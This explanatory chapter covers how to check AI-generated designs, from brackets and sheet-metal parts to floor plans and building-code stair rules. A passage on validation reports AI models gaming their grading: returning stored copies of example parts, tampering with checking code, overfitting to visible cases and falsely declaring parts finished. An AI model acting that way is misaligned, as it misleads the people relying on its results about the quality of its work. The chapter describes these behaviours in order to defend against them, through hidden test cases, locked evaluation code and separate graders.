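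The simplest defences are tests of connection and mass. The solid count and the overlap check can catch floating and stacked pieces. Multiplying volume by density gives a mass to compare with the one used in the simulation. A 12 mm aluminium arm should weigh about 65 g before drilling, so a simulation that uses 30 g has the wrong material or the wrong shape. These tests take seconds, but somebody has to think of each one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that users of Google's AlphaEvolve, which also searches by rewriting programs, said such loopholes take a lot of effort to close. New ones commonly appeared even though an AI critic reviewed each set-up for known loopholes before the search began.

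Another defence is to change the dimensions and loads slightly and run the simulation again. Making the 12 mm arm 0.1 mm thinner should raise its stress by about 1.7%. If the stress jumps by 30%, the original result probably depended on a quirk of the mesh. Microscopic slivers would probably fail a similar test, but a floating panel would pass because it stays in the light when it moves a little. Increasing and decreasing each of three dimensions and the load angle, one at a time, takes eight extra simulations. One simulation took 4.6 minutes in the MechStyle experiment, so eight would take about 37 minutes per design, which makes sense only for finalists.

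A second solver helps most if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. In the opening example, a second check with the same error rates would pass about 45 of the 47.5 sound brackets and only 2.4 of the unsound ones. The sound share would rise from 50% to 95%, though the second check would also reject two or three sound designs. Real solvers are rarely this independent. If both use the same wrong support for the arm, they will calculate the same wrong stress. The second solver also has to be kept out of the search, or the generator will start to exploit its errors too.

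The computing time needed to check a design with a second program varies widely. For a wing's cross-section, Fazliani and colleagues list about a millisecond for the surrogate and half a second for XFOIL, an established airflow program. The two differed by about 9% on the lift-to-drag ratio of the best design, and by up to about 18% on some others. For a whole car, Fazliani and colleagues list about a minute of processor time for the surrogate and 90 hours for a full simulation.

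For surrogates, a safeguard that takes less computation is to forbid designs too far from the training data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) does this by measuring each wing's distance from the 20 most similar wings in the data. The rule may also exclude a new design that really is better. The alternative is to add more training data. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026), a surrogate's average error on an unfamiliar family of cars fell from 14.9% to 1.8% after the researchers added 120 simulations of that family and extended the model.

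Withholding some of the checks prevents the generator from tailoring its designs to them. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 AI models long engineering tasks with some example cases, then graded the work on both those and hidden cases. Average scores (out of 100) were higher on the example cases than on the hidden ones, by 19 points for turning drawings into CAD files, 13 for designing an aircraft, and 3 for concrete buildings. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar hidden ones. Most of the gap seems to come from overfitting, not deliberate cheating. Telling the models to validate their work more carefully on the example cases didn't improve their hidden scores.

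Hidden checks can't guide repairs, and the experiment with pass-or-fail feedback suggests how much worse a generator can do without detailed results. A reasonable compromise is to return full results from some load cases and keep others for the final decision. For the bracket, the hidden cases might include a sideways or off-centre load. Each time somebody revises the design after it fails a hidden case, that case is no longer hidden, so the hidden cases eventually run out.

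The generator should also be unable to edit the results. Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the task or its grading in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). In ten of them, the model's program returned stored copies of the public example parts instead of reading the drawing. Some models tampered with the checking code, but this never raised a score because a separate program did the grading with its own clean copy. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu, 2026) reports tampering attempts in about half of the runs on machine-learning tasks. Locking the evaluation code stopped them but made the typical run 25% to 31% longer. The two rates are so far apart that neither is a good forecast for CAD. For the bracket, the AI tool should supply only the geometry, and the user's own program should set the material, supports and 500 N load.

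Human reviewers should spend their time on the top scorers, where exploits are most likely, and on any design that suddenly scores far above its predecessors. An engineer would notice a floating panel but could easily miss a sliver half a millimetre wide, so reviewers need measurements as well as pictures. AI reviewers are a doubtful substitute. In *MechFoundry* (2026), two panels of AI models graded the same engineering simulations and agreed only slightly better than chance on the geometry, supports and materials (kappa 0.19 to 0.25, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa can understate agreement when most grades are the same, but these scores give little reason to rely on either panel.

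The checker needs reviewing too. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) tightened their own geometry tests and regraded 519 results. Eighteen changed from pass to fail, including 17 of the 48 cases in which an AI agent had declared a valid but incorrect part finished. The original tests had therefore missed more than a third of such parts. None changed from fail to pass, as would be expected from stricter tests. However, a mechanical engineer who reviewed a sample without seeing the grades accepted 3 of 18 parts that the tests had wrongly failed, excluding one task with an ambiguous description.

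Rodrigues and colleagues also found that they could prevent many false claims of success by requiring an agent to see measurements of its final version before calling a part finished. When agents wrote a part in one attempt, 14.1% of the results were valid solids that the agent wrongly called finished. With the requirement, the share fell to 3.2%, but each part took two or three rounds instead of one.

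## Building the limits into the generator

The checks described so far act as filters. A generator produces a design, and software or a person accepts or rejects it. Filtering works with any generator, but it can take many attempts. If a share $p$ of the designs passes and the attempts are independent, the number needed for a probability $c$ of at least one pass is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

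rounded up. With a pass rate of 5%, a 95% chance of at least one pass takes 59 attempts. The average wait is only 20, but 36% of users would still have nothing after 20.

| Designs that pass | Attempts for a 95% chance of one pass | Checking time at 1 second each | Checking time at 4.6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 20% | 14 | 14 seconds | 1.1 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 1 minute | 4.5 hours |
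| 1% | 299 | 5 minutes | 23 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 9.6 days |

The last column uses the time for one simulation in the MechStyle experiment. Running the quick checks first reduces the number of simulations, but generating the designs also takes time. GPT-6 Astra's complex text designs took 97 minutes each on average, so 59 of them would take about four days. More attempts also don't help if the generator makes the same mistake every time, such as leaving out the bracket's screw holes.

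The alternative is to constrain the generator, so that more of its designs pass or certain faults can't occur at all.

### A format that can't express the fault

A two-part mould can't release a part with an undercut, a recess that hooks over the mould. Kim, Kwon and Kang (2024), in *Deep Generative Design for Mass Production*, removed undercuts by changing how the generator describes a shape:

1. Choose the direction in which the mould opens, for example vertical.
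2. Place a grid of 256 × 256 points above the part and another below it.
3. From each point, measure the distance to the first surface in that direction. This gives two depth images, one of the top and one of the bottom.
4. Train a diffusion model on these pairs of images. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a new image appears.
5. Turn each new pair into a solid by filling the space between the two surfaces.

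If the grids are a distance $H$ apart, the material above each point of the lower grid runs from height $D_{\text{bottom}}$ to height $H-D_{\text{top}}$. Every vertical line therefore passes through at most one stretch of material, and no undercut is possible. The only condition is that the surfaces don't cross:

$$D_{\text{top}}+D_{\text{bottom}}\le H$$

Suppose the grids touch the top and bottom of the bracket's 40 mm mounting block, with the pocket opening upwards. Over most of the block, both distances are zero and material fills all 40 mm. Over the pocket, the top distance is 30 mm, so material fills only the bottom 10 mm. If the mould opened sideways, every line would meet the outside of the block first, and the software would fill in the pocket, leaving a block that is easy to release from its mould but can't hold the arm.

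On the project's web page, also called *Deep Generative Design for Mass Production* (2026), Kim writes that the network "literally cannot generate shapes that violate the manufacturability requirement." *CAST*, a follow-up by the same three researchers (Kim, Kwon and Kang, 2026), limits the guarantee to undercuts in the chosen direction. The guarantee doesn't cover draft, wall thickness, tolerances, or how the metal fills the mould and solidifies. The format also fills in sideways holes, so the software has to recut them afterwards, and the factory has to drill them or use sliding mould pieces.

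Removing undercuts adds material. When the researchers converted 230 existing jet-engine brackets to depth images and back, their volume rose by a median of 7.8%. The brackets also became stiffer, with their largest movement falling by a median of 14% to 24%, depending on the load.

The format also doesn't ensure that a bracket is in one piece. The researchers trained two kinds of diffusion model three times each and generated 256 brackets from every run. The median number of separate pieces per bracket ranged from 4 to 15. Most of the extra pieces must have been tiny, because the main piece held less than 99% of the material in only 52 of 768 brackets from one kind of model and in none from the other. The brackets from that second kind, however, were much closer to copies of the training designs. In both kinds, the two surfaces also crossed at under 0.5% of points, which breaks the one condition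 that the guarantee depends on. Generated brackets therefore still need to be checked for separate pieces and crossings.

*STAMP* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar format for pressed sheet-metal panels, such as the inner frame of a car bonnet. One image stores the sheet's height at each point and marks the openings, and the thickness is fixed. After each step of noise removal, the software writes the required edge heights back into the image so that the panel meets the surrounding parts.

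In the experiment, a generator trained on five panels obeyed the built-in limits as fully as one trained on 7,660, but it mostly repeated the same few layouts. The average difference between two layouts (one minus their IoU) was 0.014 with five training panels, 0.122 with 500 and 0.105 with all 7,660. A fixed thickness can't represent how a real press stretches and thins the sheet.

### Writing the rules into the program

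Some limits are hard to express as a picture but easy to write as instructions. Wittig Adão, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SheetGen*, present a program that designs bent sheet-metal parts without any machine learning. The user enters the flat surfaces that the part must include and the positions of its holes. For a shelf bracket, one surface might lie against the wall and the other under the shelf. The program then works in stages:

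1. It measures the distance from each hole to the edges, and moves an edge outwards if it is too close. It can also split a surface with many holes in two, which creates more edges to connect.
2. It lists the ways of linking the surfaces into one part.
3. It joins each pair of linked surfaces with no bends if possible, otherwise with one or two. Beside each bend it leaves enough flat material for the press brake's die to support.
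4. It discards connections that bend too sharply.
5. It merges the remaining connections into complete parts and rejects any that cut through themselves.

The researchers tested the results by rebuilding each part in CAD software and then simulating the bending in a commercial program. They counted a part as manufacturable if it failed only because it hit the tools and different tools would solve the problem.

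| Task | Compared with | Comparison designs that passed | SheetGen designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two surfaces, three holes | The same program without its rules | 4 of 10 | 18 of 28 |
| Seven surfaces | An earlier generator | 0 of 2 | 48 of 56 |
| Mount for a cylinder | Engineering students | 10 of 14 | 24 of 25 |

The first comparison is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the rules. The rules raised the pass rate from 40% to 64%, and splitting surfaces nearly tripled the number of designs. Someone checking the 28 designs in random order would have a 96% chance of finding one that passes within the first three. The second comparison includes only two designs from the earlier generator, and the students in the third were CAD novices. Each comparison also covers only one set of surfaces, so the pass rate for a new part could be quite different.

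Every design in the first test obeyed every rule in the program. The ten failures came from problems the rules didn't cover, mainly the part colliding with the tools or with itself during bending. SheetGen also can't keep an area clear of metal, so it might run a flange through the space where the books go.

It also does not check strength. Its exported parts are 1 mm thick by default. The beam formula gives a stress of 15,000 MPa in a flat arm of that thickness under the bracket's 500 N load, more than 50 times the yield stress. Wittig Adão and colleagues point out that a designer can strengthen a sheet-metal part by using thicker sheet without changing its layout. But thicker sheet generally needs larger bends and longer flanges, so the rules would have to run again with new limits.

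Writing rules takes expert time. In a BMW-funded thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Engineering Design*, Fan (2026) argues that hand-programmed generators are slow and expensive to develop and virtually always tied to one project. A neural network can instead learn the corrections. In *McGAN*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained one network to divide a part into regions and another to redraw the regions that a mould couldn't produce. They demonstrated it only on two-dimensional injection-moulding examples. A learned correction can also fail in ways a fixed rule can't, so the redrawn part needs checking against the original rules.

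### Training on invalid designs

Most generators learn only from good designs, so nothing in their training marks the boundary between a good design and a bad one that looks similar. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, added bad designs to the training. They used a GAN whose discriminator, the network that judges the designs, sorts them into three groups (valid, invalid and generated) instead of just real and generated. For a design $x$, the discriminator's ideal score for group $c$ is

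$$f_c(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_{\text{valid}}(x)+p_{\text{invalid}}(x)+p_{\text{generated}}(x)}$$

where $p_c(x)$ is how common designs like $x$ are in that group. The generator learns to produce designs that the discriminator places in the valid group. It could do this by repeating a few safe designs, so the researchers also reward it for variety. An older method puts invalid and generated designs in the same group, which makes this kind of repetition more likely.

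The table gives the share of invalid designs for four of the tasks they tried. In the last task, the designs are flat structures from topology optimisation, and a structure is invalid if it is in more than one piece.

| Task | Trained on valid designs only | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welded beam | 1.74% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.77% | 2.85% | 5.46% |
| Ship hull | 93.97% | 93.54% | 92.05% |
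| Topology optimisation | 32.8% | 15.5% | 14.8% |

The new method produced significantly fewer invalid designs than the ordinary GAN in eight of 12 engineering tasks, not counting topology optimisation. In the other four, the difference could be due to chance. The paper's headline result, a sixth as many invalid samples from an eighth of the data, comes from an artificial two-dimensional problem. The improvement was much smaller for ship hulls, where the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of a valid hull fell from 49 to 37.

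The choice of bad examples affected how many designs were invalid. In the topology task, the researchers first made bad examples by adding small floating patches to good structures, and 17.6% of the new method's designs were invalid. When they used disconnected structures generated by an ordinary GAN instead, the figure fell to 14.8%. The GAN's real mistakes were probably harder to tell from good designs than the artificial ones. For the bracket, a rejected arm with a screw hole almost touching its edge should therefore be a more useful example than an arm cut in half.

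A filter produces such examples whenever it rejects a design, and keeping them takes very little effort. Factories rarely keep rejected designs, as Ballegeer and Benoit noted, but anyone running an automatic checker can.

### Steering a diffusion model with physics

Topology optimisation is slow because it repeats a finite element simulation many times. Researchers therefore trained networks to generate the finished structure in one step. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (Mazé and Ahmed, 2022) describes the best known of these, TopologyGAN, from 2021. Its inputs included maps of the stress and strain energy in the block before any material was removed. It was trained to match the optimiser's output pixel by pixel.

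A network can match almost every pixel and still produce a structure that doesn't work. Suppose the picture is 64 × 64 pixels and a load-bearing strut is two pixels wide. If the network leaves a one-pixel gap across the strut, only 2 of 4,096 pixels are wrong, an error of 0.05%, but no force can cross the gap. A floating speck of material adds a similarly small error. The optimiser's answer may not be the best one either, so even a perfect copy can fall short. Similarity scores have the same weaknesses for finished parts, but here the weaknesses also affect what the network learns.

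A better measure is compliance, which is the load multiplied by how far the loaded point moves:

$$C=f^{\top}u$$

Here $f$ lists the forces and $u$ the movements. The bracket's 12 mm arm sags 0.8 mm under 500 N, so its compliance is about 400 N mm, compared with 1,400 N mm for the 8 mm arm. A lower value means a stiffer structure, and a broken strut increases compliance sharply.

Mazé and Ahmed built compliance into a diffusion model called TopoDiff. They trained two helper networks to read a half-finished, noisy picture. One predicts its compliance, $c(x)$, and the other the probability that it has no floating material, $p(x)$. At each step, the diffusion model proposes an average next picture $\mu$, and the helpers shift it:

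$$\mu'=\mu-\lambda_c\Sigma\nabla c(x)+\lambda_p\Sigma\nabla\log p(x)$$

The gradients $\nabla$ give the pixel changes that would lower the compliance or make floating material less likely. $\Sigma$ is the spread of the model's proposals, and the two $\lambda$ values set how strongly each helper influences the design. The helpers are used only once the picture is clear enough to evaluate. Compared with a leading GAN, TopoDiff reduced the average error in physical performance by a factor of eight and the number of infeasible structures by a factor of eleven.

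That is a large improvement, but TopoDiff does not guarantee that a design will be stiff or connected, because both helpers only give estimates. As with any surrogate, pushing hard towards low predicted compliance can also exploit the predictor's errors.

Later work used more direct measures. *Diffusing the Optimal Topology* (2023) compares models by how much their designs' compliance differs from that of the optimiser's answer, how far off the amount of material is, whether any material is floating, and whether there is any material where the load acts. Every model passed the last test, so it no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones.

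These early models worked on small, fixed grids. Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025), in *Optimize Any Topology*, trained a diffusion model on 2.2 million optimised structures so that it could handle any rectangular shape, resolution, load and support. *OAT3D* (2026) extends this to three dimensions, with up to 512 cells along each side. It produces a raw structure 45 times faster than direct optimisation, but a structure of similar stiffness (measured by compliance) only 3.65 times faster, presumably because the raw structure has to be corrected with physics. The smaller speedup is therefore the relevant one for parts that must carry a load.

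Correcting a design after generation can also preserve a limit built into the format. In *CAST*, an optimiser takes a generated bracket and moves its top and bottom surfaces up or down 60 times, guided by finite element analysis. The optimiser edits the same two depth images, so it can't introduce an undercut. It reduced compliance in 193 of 200 brackets, by a median of 36.8% across all 200. Some of the gain may come from added material, because the method discourages changes in volume but doesn't forbid them. The same simulation guided and scored the changes using slightly blurred surfaces, and the researchers didn't simulate the final sharp-edged solids.

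*STAMP* uses two surrogate models to guide its optimiser and scores the results with a third that played no part in the search. For six panels, the third model predicted an average of 24.8% less movement, with 3.2% more mass. Using a separate model for scoring gives better protection against designs that exploit a surrogate's errors, but all three models learned from the same designs and may share errors. None of the improved panels went through a new simulation.

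### Rewarding CAD programs that pass

These topology models draw shapes, but many current tools write CAD programs instead. Developers can train such a model by reinforcement learning, using checks as rewards. The model writes several programs for the same brief, and software runs each one and gives it a score $r_i$. One common method then compares each score with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

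Training makes the choices behind a program more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The score doesn't have to be differentiable, so any check that returns a number can serve as a reward.

Quick geometric checks are much easier to use as training rewards than simulations of stress or airflow, because they are faster. Checking whether the program runs, whether the solid is valid and how far it overlaps a reference takes seconds or less. If training needed 10,000 programs and each needed a 4.6-minute simulation, running the simulations one after another would take 32 days.

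A quick reward misses the same things as the score it uses. Suppose the reward is IoU with the original 5 mm arm, and the model writes four programs. One crashes and scores 0. The other three produce the arm without holes (0.98), the arm with misplaced holes (0.96) and the 8 mm arm (0.63). The average is 0.64, so training would most strongly encourage the arm without holes, which can't be fixed to a wall, and slightly discourage the 8 mm arm, which is the strongest.

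For the same reason, a gain on the rewarded checks may not carry over to others. Learning to write valid solids should help with any check that needs a valid solid, but there is much less reason to expect it to improve clearances or safety factors, which the reward never measured. In *CADEngBench*, fewer than half of the usable solids also met the brief. Before choosing a model trained this way, a buyer should ask for its results before and after training on a check that the developers didn't reward, such as minimum wall thickness.

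Manufacturing rules could also serve as rewards in training. Wittig Adão and colleagues suggest this as a future step for sheet metal, and it would take fairly little computation because their rules need no simulation. The model could then find layouts that nobody had programmed, but training could also reward it for satisfying the rules in unintended ways.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it guarantees | Variety of designs | Data needed | To change the process |
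|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Whatever the filter tests correctly | Anything the generator can make | None | Edit the rule |
| Depth images | No undercuts in one direction | No hidden cavities or side holes | 211 brackets in *CAST* | Find a new format and retrain |
| Explicit rules | The rules in the program | Only the programmed types of connection | None | Write new rules |
| Invalid examples | Nothing | Can shrink to a few safe designs | Valid and invalid designs | Collect new examples and retrain |
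| Physics guidance | Nothing | Depends on the training designs | 30,000 to 2.2 million structures in the work above | Train new helpers |
| Rewards | Nothing | Can narrow towards high scorers | Briefs and an automatic score | Change the reward and retrain |

The methods with firm guarantees cover only a few faults, and they work by excluding some shapes altogether, which can exclude good designs as well as bad ones. In the SheetGen comparison, the students' ideas varied more than the program's layouts, although the program also found workable layouts that none of the students had thought of. The statistical methods exclude fewer shapes but can only change how often a fault occurs. Reducing disconnected structures from 33% to 15% avoids many wasted attempts, but users still have to check each design they plan to build.

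Some systems fall between filtering and constraint. BrickGPT's rollback, for example, removes unstable bricks and lets the model continue, which wastes less work than rejecting the whole structure.

### Why a separate filter is still worth having

Manufacturing limits change more often than generators do. Suppose the workshop can no longer get the 5 mm cutter for the bracket's pocket and has to use a 6 mm one. If the limit is in a filter, somebody changes the minimum corner radius from 2.5 mm to 3 mm and reruns the check on every design in the folder. If a network has learned the old limit from examples, its developers have to relabel the examples and train it again. A customer using a commercial AI tool usually can't retrain the network.

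People can also audit a separate check. An engineer can read the rule, try it on parts known to be good or bad, and record which version a design passed. Rodrigues and colleagues, for instance, tightened their geometry tests and regraded their existing results. Nobody can correct a limit inside a trained network this way, because nobody can locate it.

Filtering also works well when there is time for it. Regenwetter and colleagues found that generating designs until a learned classifier accepted one gave a higher share of valid designs than their best generator did. But they estimate that filtering an ordinary generator's ship hulls would take about 33 times as long per hull as using a generator trained on invalid examples, and 222 times as long in a bad case. The delay matters only if generation is slow, and 92% of the trained generator's hulls were still invalid.

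Constrained generators need a filter too. Wittig Adão and colleagues recommend a bending simulation before anyone makes a SheetGen part, and the *CAST* researchers expect further process checks before casting. The filter should not simply reuse the generator's code. If a programmer has typed a minimum flange length of 5 mm instead of 15 mm and both programs use that number, the filter will pass every part the generator makes with too short a flange.

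A sensible approach is to build the limits that hold in every workshop into the generator and leave the ones that change to the filter. If a foundry will cast the mounting block, the generator can use a format that can't represent undercuts, with the mould opening in line with the pocket. The limit on corner radius depends on which cutters the workshop has that month, so the filter should check that limit.

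## Checking AI-generated buildings

If the first shelf bracket bends, the workshop can change the drawing and make another, but a builder normally constructs a house only once, so there is no prototype to load until it breaks. The design also depends on the ground. The same house might need only shallow footings on rock but deep piles in soft clay, and a drawing of the house doesn't show which. Electricians, plumbers and carpenters work inside the same walls, so a pipe that runs through a beam can delay several of them.

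Most buildings also need official permission. Building codes set legal minimums for stairs, fire escapes and other features, and they vary from place to place. According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, a housing project there may need more than 30 approvals from 7 departments. A typical application for a small residential building, such as a townhouse, goes through 2.6 rounds of checks for missing documents and then 3.7 rounds of detailed review. Each round takes about a month, so a generated design that breaks the rules can delay construction by months.

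### Images, floor plans and building models

An image of a building leaves out even more than an image of a bracket, because most of a building is inside. It can also look more technical than it is. designboom's *AI generates speculative axonometric construction drawings of modern concrete houses* shows pictures that Stephen Coorlas made with the image generator Midjourney. They look like construction drawings, but that doesn't mean they have dimensions a builder can rely on.

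A floor plan shows the rooms from above. If the file stores each room's corners as coordinates, software can measure the rooms and look for overlaps. A building information model (BIM) is a three-dimensional model that stores data about each element, which for a wall can include its material and fire rating as well as its shape. Programs exchange these models in a standard format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), which does for buildings roughly what STEP does for parts.

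| Form | What someone can check | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Image | General appearance | Dimensions, hidden rooms, structure |
| Floor plan | Room sizes, overlaps, doors, length of stairs | Heights, materials, pipes, ground |
| BIM | Also heights, pipes that hit beams, and fire ratings | Anything that nobody entered |

Many generators avoid IFC because it is verbose. *FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout that takes more than 10,000 characters in IFC but 642 in the paper's own format. The short version is enough for an early concept, but somebody has to add most of the data a code check requires.

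If the plan is an image, someone first has to extract its geometry, and AI models have been unreliable at this. *When Should a Network Emit Geometry, and When Should It Detect It?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 plans. The model scored 0.811 with a loose tolerance on positions but 0.472 with a tighter one, so it got the layout roughly right but not the dimensions. In *Blueprint-Bench* (2025), language models repeatedly described neighbouring rooms as connected when no door joined them. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

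### A stair that doesn't fit

Suppose an AI tool draws a two-storey office with 3.2 m from one floor to the next and a straight stair 2.5 m long. Section 11B-504.2 of the California Building Code, reproduced in Corada's *11B-504 Stairways*, requires risers (the vertical part of each step) to be at most 178 mm high and treads (the part people stand on) to be at least 279 mm deep. Lapeyre Stair, a manufacturer, gives the same basic limits for the International Building Code, on which many US codes are based.

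For a storey height $H$, the smallest number of risers $n$ and the shortest run $R$ (the stair's horizontal length) are

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{H}{178}\right\rceil,\qquad R=(n-1)\times 279$$

with every length in millimetres and the brackets meaning "round up". There is one tread fewer than there are risers because the last step up lands on the upper floor. Dividing 3,200 by 178 gives 17.98, so the stair needs 18 risers and 17 treads. The treads take up 4,743 mm, or about 4.7 m, before any landings.

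The 2.5 m stair is therefore too short. Fitting 17 treads into that length would make each one 147 mm deep, about half the minimum. Keeping the treads at 279 mm would leave room for only eight, and each riser would then be 356 mm high, twice the maximum.

Houses usually have looser limits. InterNACHI's *Stairway Rise and Run*, from an association of home inspectors, gives a maximum riser of 196 mm and a minimum tread of 254 mm. The stair would then need 17 risers and 4.06 m of run, so it would still fail. Folding the office stair in half around a landing wouldn't work either, because each flight would take 2.23 m and a landing 0.9 m deep would bring the total to more than 3.1 m. The designer would have to rearrange the rooms around the stair, probably on both floors.

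Even the correct stair has almost no margin. Eighteen risers of 178 mm reach 3,204 mm. If the flooring upstairs is 5 mm thicker than the flooring downstairs, the stair needs a nineteenth riser and 5.02 m of run.

### How researchers score floor plans

Researchers could run the stair check on every generated plan that includes a stair and a storey height, but they have mostly scored floor plans in other ways. The review *Computer-Aided Layout Generation for Building Design* (2025) lists the usual measures, including the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the picture score discussed earlier. A better FID doesn't guarantee better geometry. *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* (2026) reports sets of plans that matched the extent of real plans more closely but had a worse FID.

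Another measure, Compatibility, tests whether the right rooms connect. The user supplies a graph like the ones in *MUSE*, with rooms instead of parts and required connections instead of joints. Software extracts the same kind of graph from the generated plan and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. A missing connection between the kitchen and the dining room adds one to the score, and a perfect match scores zero.

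The third common measure is a vote on which plans look realistic. Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used all three measures to test a language model they trained on real apartment plans. Forty volunteers, none of whom had ever designed a floor plan, compared the model's plans with real ones and found them about equally realistic.

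On plans with eight rooms, the model's Compatibility score (lower is better) was 0.15, compared with 2.5 for HouseDiffusion, an earlier generator. Lara and colleagues report this 94% reduction after generating ten plans for each request and keeping the one with the least overlap between rooms, using Compatibility to break ties. With a single plan per request, the score was 1.89, 24% lower than HouseDiffusion's.

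Lara and colleagues also measured overlaps between rooms, which the older scores don't include. Rooms overlapped in 26% of single attempts, 13% of plans chosen as the best of ten, and 10% of those chosen as the best of a hundred. The overlaps were usually small, but two rooms can't occupy the same floor space, so someone has to redraw those plans. Because they didn't test escape routes, daylight, accessibility or structure, the researchers warn that good scores are not evidence that a plan complies with building codes or is ready for construction.

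### What direct checks find

In *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (2026), Shao, of the architecture firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, ran a set of direct checks on four published generators and on real apartments. Shao explains that building codes contain very little about the shape of a room, and so set the limits for two shape checks such that each, used alone, would reject 5% of real plans. One check looks for rooms with awkward outlines. The other divides a room's short side by its long side and compares the result with a minimum for that type of room.

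Before running these checks, the software excludes plans whose rooms overlap or leave gaps. It also gives no result for plans that pass both checks but have walls that don't meet at right angles. The last column of the table counts both groups, along with a few plans that the software couldn't process.

| Source of the plans | Passed | Failed a shape check | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real apartments, Asia | 91.3% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
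| Real apartments, Switzerland | 70.3% | 8.7% | 20.9% |
| House-GAN++ | 58.2% | 30.8% | 11.1% |
| House-GAN | 48.7% | 40.2% | 11.1% |
| GSDiff | 4.0% | 8.9% | 87.1% |
| HouseDiffusion | 1.1% | 22.2% | 76.7% |

The result is clearest for House-GAN++. The room-proportion check alone rejected 33.7% of its usable plans, compared with 5% of real plans. The check rejected only 5.8% of real plans redrawn in House-GAN++'s training format, so the file format doesn't explain the difference. House-GAN's plans failed the check just as often, but so did real plans redrawn in its training format, so the format may be the cause.

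The low pass rates of the other two generators are harder to interpret. Most of GSDiff's plans received no verdict because their walls weren't at right angles, and a fifth of the real Swiss apartments were excluded for the same reason. HouseDiffusion has a more serious fault. Two rooms overlapped in 62.7% of its plans, typically by 1.35 m².

Compatibility scores barely predicted which House-GAN and House-GAN++ plans would pass. A plan can connect the rooms correctly but have a bedroom too narrow for a bed.

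Shao's limits are only conventions, though, and a real Swiss apartment fails them because its kitchen is 1.3 m wide and 4.6 m long. The results also depend on the choice to set limits that reject 5% of real plans per check. With limits that rejected only 1%, the Swiss apartments' overall pass rate fell slightly below that of House-GAN++, partly because so many of the apartments have slanted walls. All four generators are older than Lara and colleagues' model, for which Shao could find no published set of plans.

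Real plans did much worse in another study. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *GreenPlanner*, tested 71,125 plans from RPLAN, the collection of Asian apartments that most floor-plan generators learn from. They checked energy use, floor area, the connections between rooms, and whether every point was within a 15 m walk of the entrance. Only 26,600 plans (37%) met all the rules. Zeng and colleagues call the rest practically unusable, but that is hard to accept because the plans come from real homes. Some plans may follow older standards, and the pictures may leave out details that the tests need. A generator that imitated this collection perfectly would still fail the same tests almost two-thirds of the time.

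Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues at the software company Autodesk developed FLOORA, a small language model that lays out whole floors of apartment buildings. It divides a building's outline into flats, corridors and cores, which hold the stairs and lifts. Software then checks that the spaces fill the outline without overlapping, that there are one to four cores and one to three corridors, and that at least 95% of the flats have correct labels and an area of at least 30 m². On the outlines of real buildings, the model produced at least one passing layout in five attempts 94% of the time, up from 38% before it was trained on architects' corrections and on the checks themselves.

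These checks count the corridors but don't test whether the corridors reach every flat. This probably explains why some layouts from larger general-purpose models passed despite poorly connected corridors. The missing test is simple if the plan records doors. *FloorSight* (2026) distinguishes rooms that only share a wall from rooms with a door or passage between them. Software can start at the entrance, follow the doors from room to room, and list every room it never reaches.

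An AI judge that compared pictures of the layouts agreed with architects' preferences 77.5% of the time. The judge is useful for ranking layouts, but it would be a poor way to find flats with no exit.

None of these four studies tests whether the building would stand up. A floor plan doesn't normally show which walls carry the floor above, so an engineer has to choose a structure before anyone can simulate the loads.

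### Turning a building code into software

The stair rule looks ideal for automation because it consists mostly of numbers. But the California clause also requires "uniform" risers, and no builder can make 18 risers exactly equal. A program needs a permitted difference. The residential code that the City of Boise's *IRC Code Handout* (2022) quotes provides one, 9.5 mm between the highest and lowest riser in a flight. With $r_i$ for the risers, $t_i$ for the treads and $\delta$ for the permitted difference, the rule becomes

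$$102\le r_i\le 178,\qquad t_i\ge 279,\qquad \max r_i-\min r_i\le\delta$$

California's minimum riser height is 102 mm. The program also needs rules for where to measure. Boise's handout excludes carpets and rugs from the measurement, which runs between the front edges of neighbouring treads. California makes an exception for some curved stairs, but only if they aren't part of a required escape route, so the program has to identify the stairs people would use in a fire.

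A model often doesn't contain the information a check needs. An AI-generated BIM might include a stair as a single solid labeled "stair", with no separate steps. Software can try to work out the risers from the shape. If it can't, it should report that the stair couldn't be checked, because a pass would hide the problem and a failure would send the designer looking for a fault that may not exist.

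Other rules need human judgement. Seattle normally requires a land survey for a site with steep slopes. An automated check marked the survey as missing from one application, but city staff waived it after consulting their ground specialists, because the builder planned to work only inside an existing basement. Staff also found it hard to define which projects needed which documents, and a program can't apply a rule that staff haven't clearly defined.

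Language models still have trouble with building models. *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham et al., 2026) includes 100 tasks that involve reading or editing IFC files, and the best system scored 50.2%. The systems often broke constraints they were supposed to preserve or made spatial mistakes, and some reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The benchmark doesn't test code compliance itself, but an AI tool that lengthens a stair has to make this kind of edit without blocking a door.
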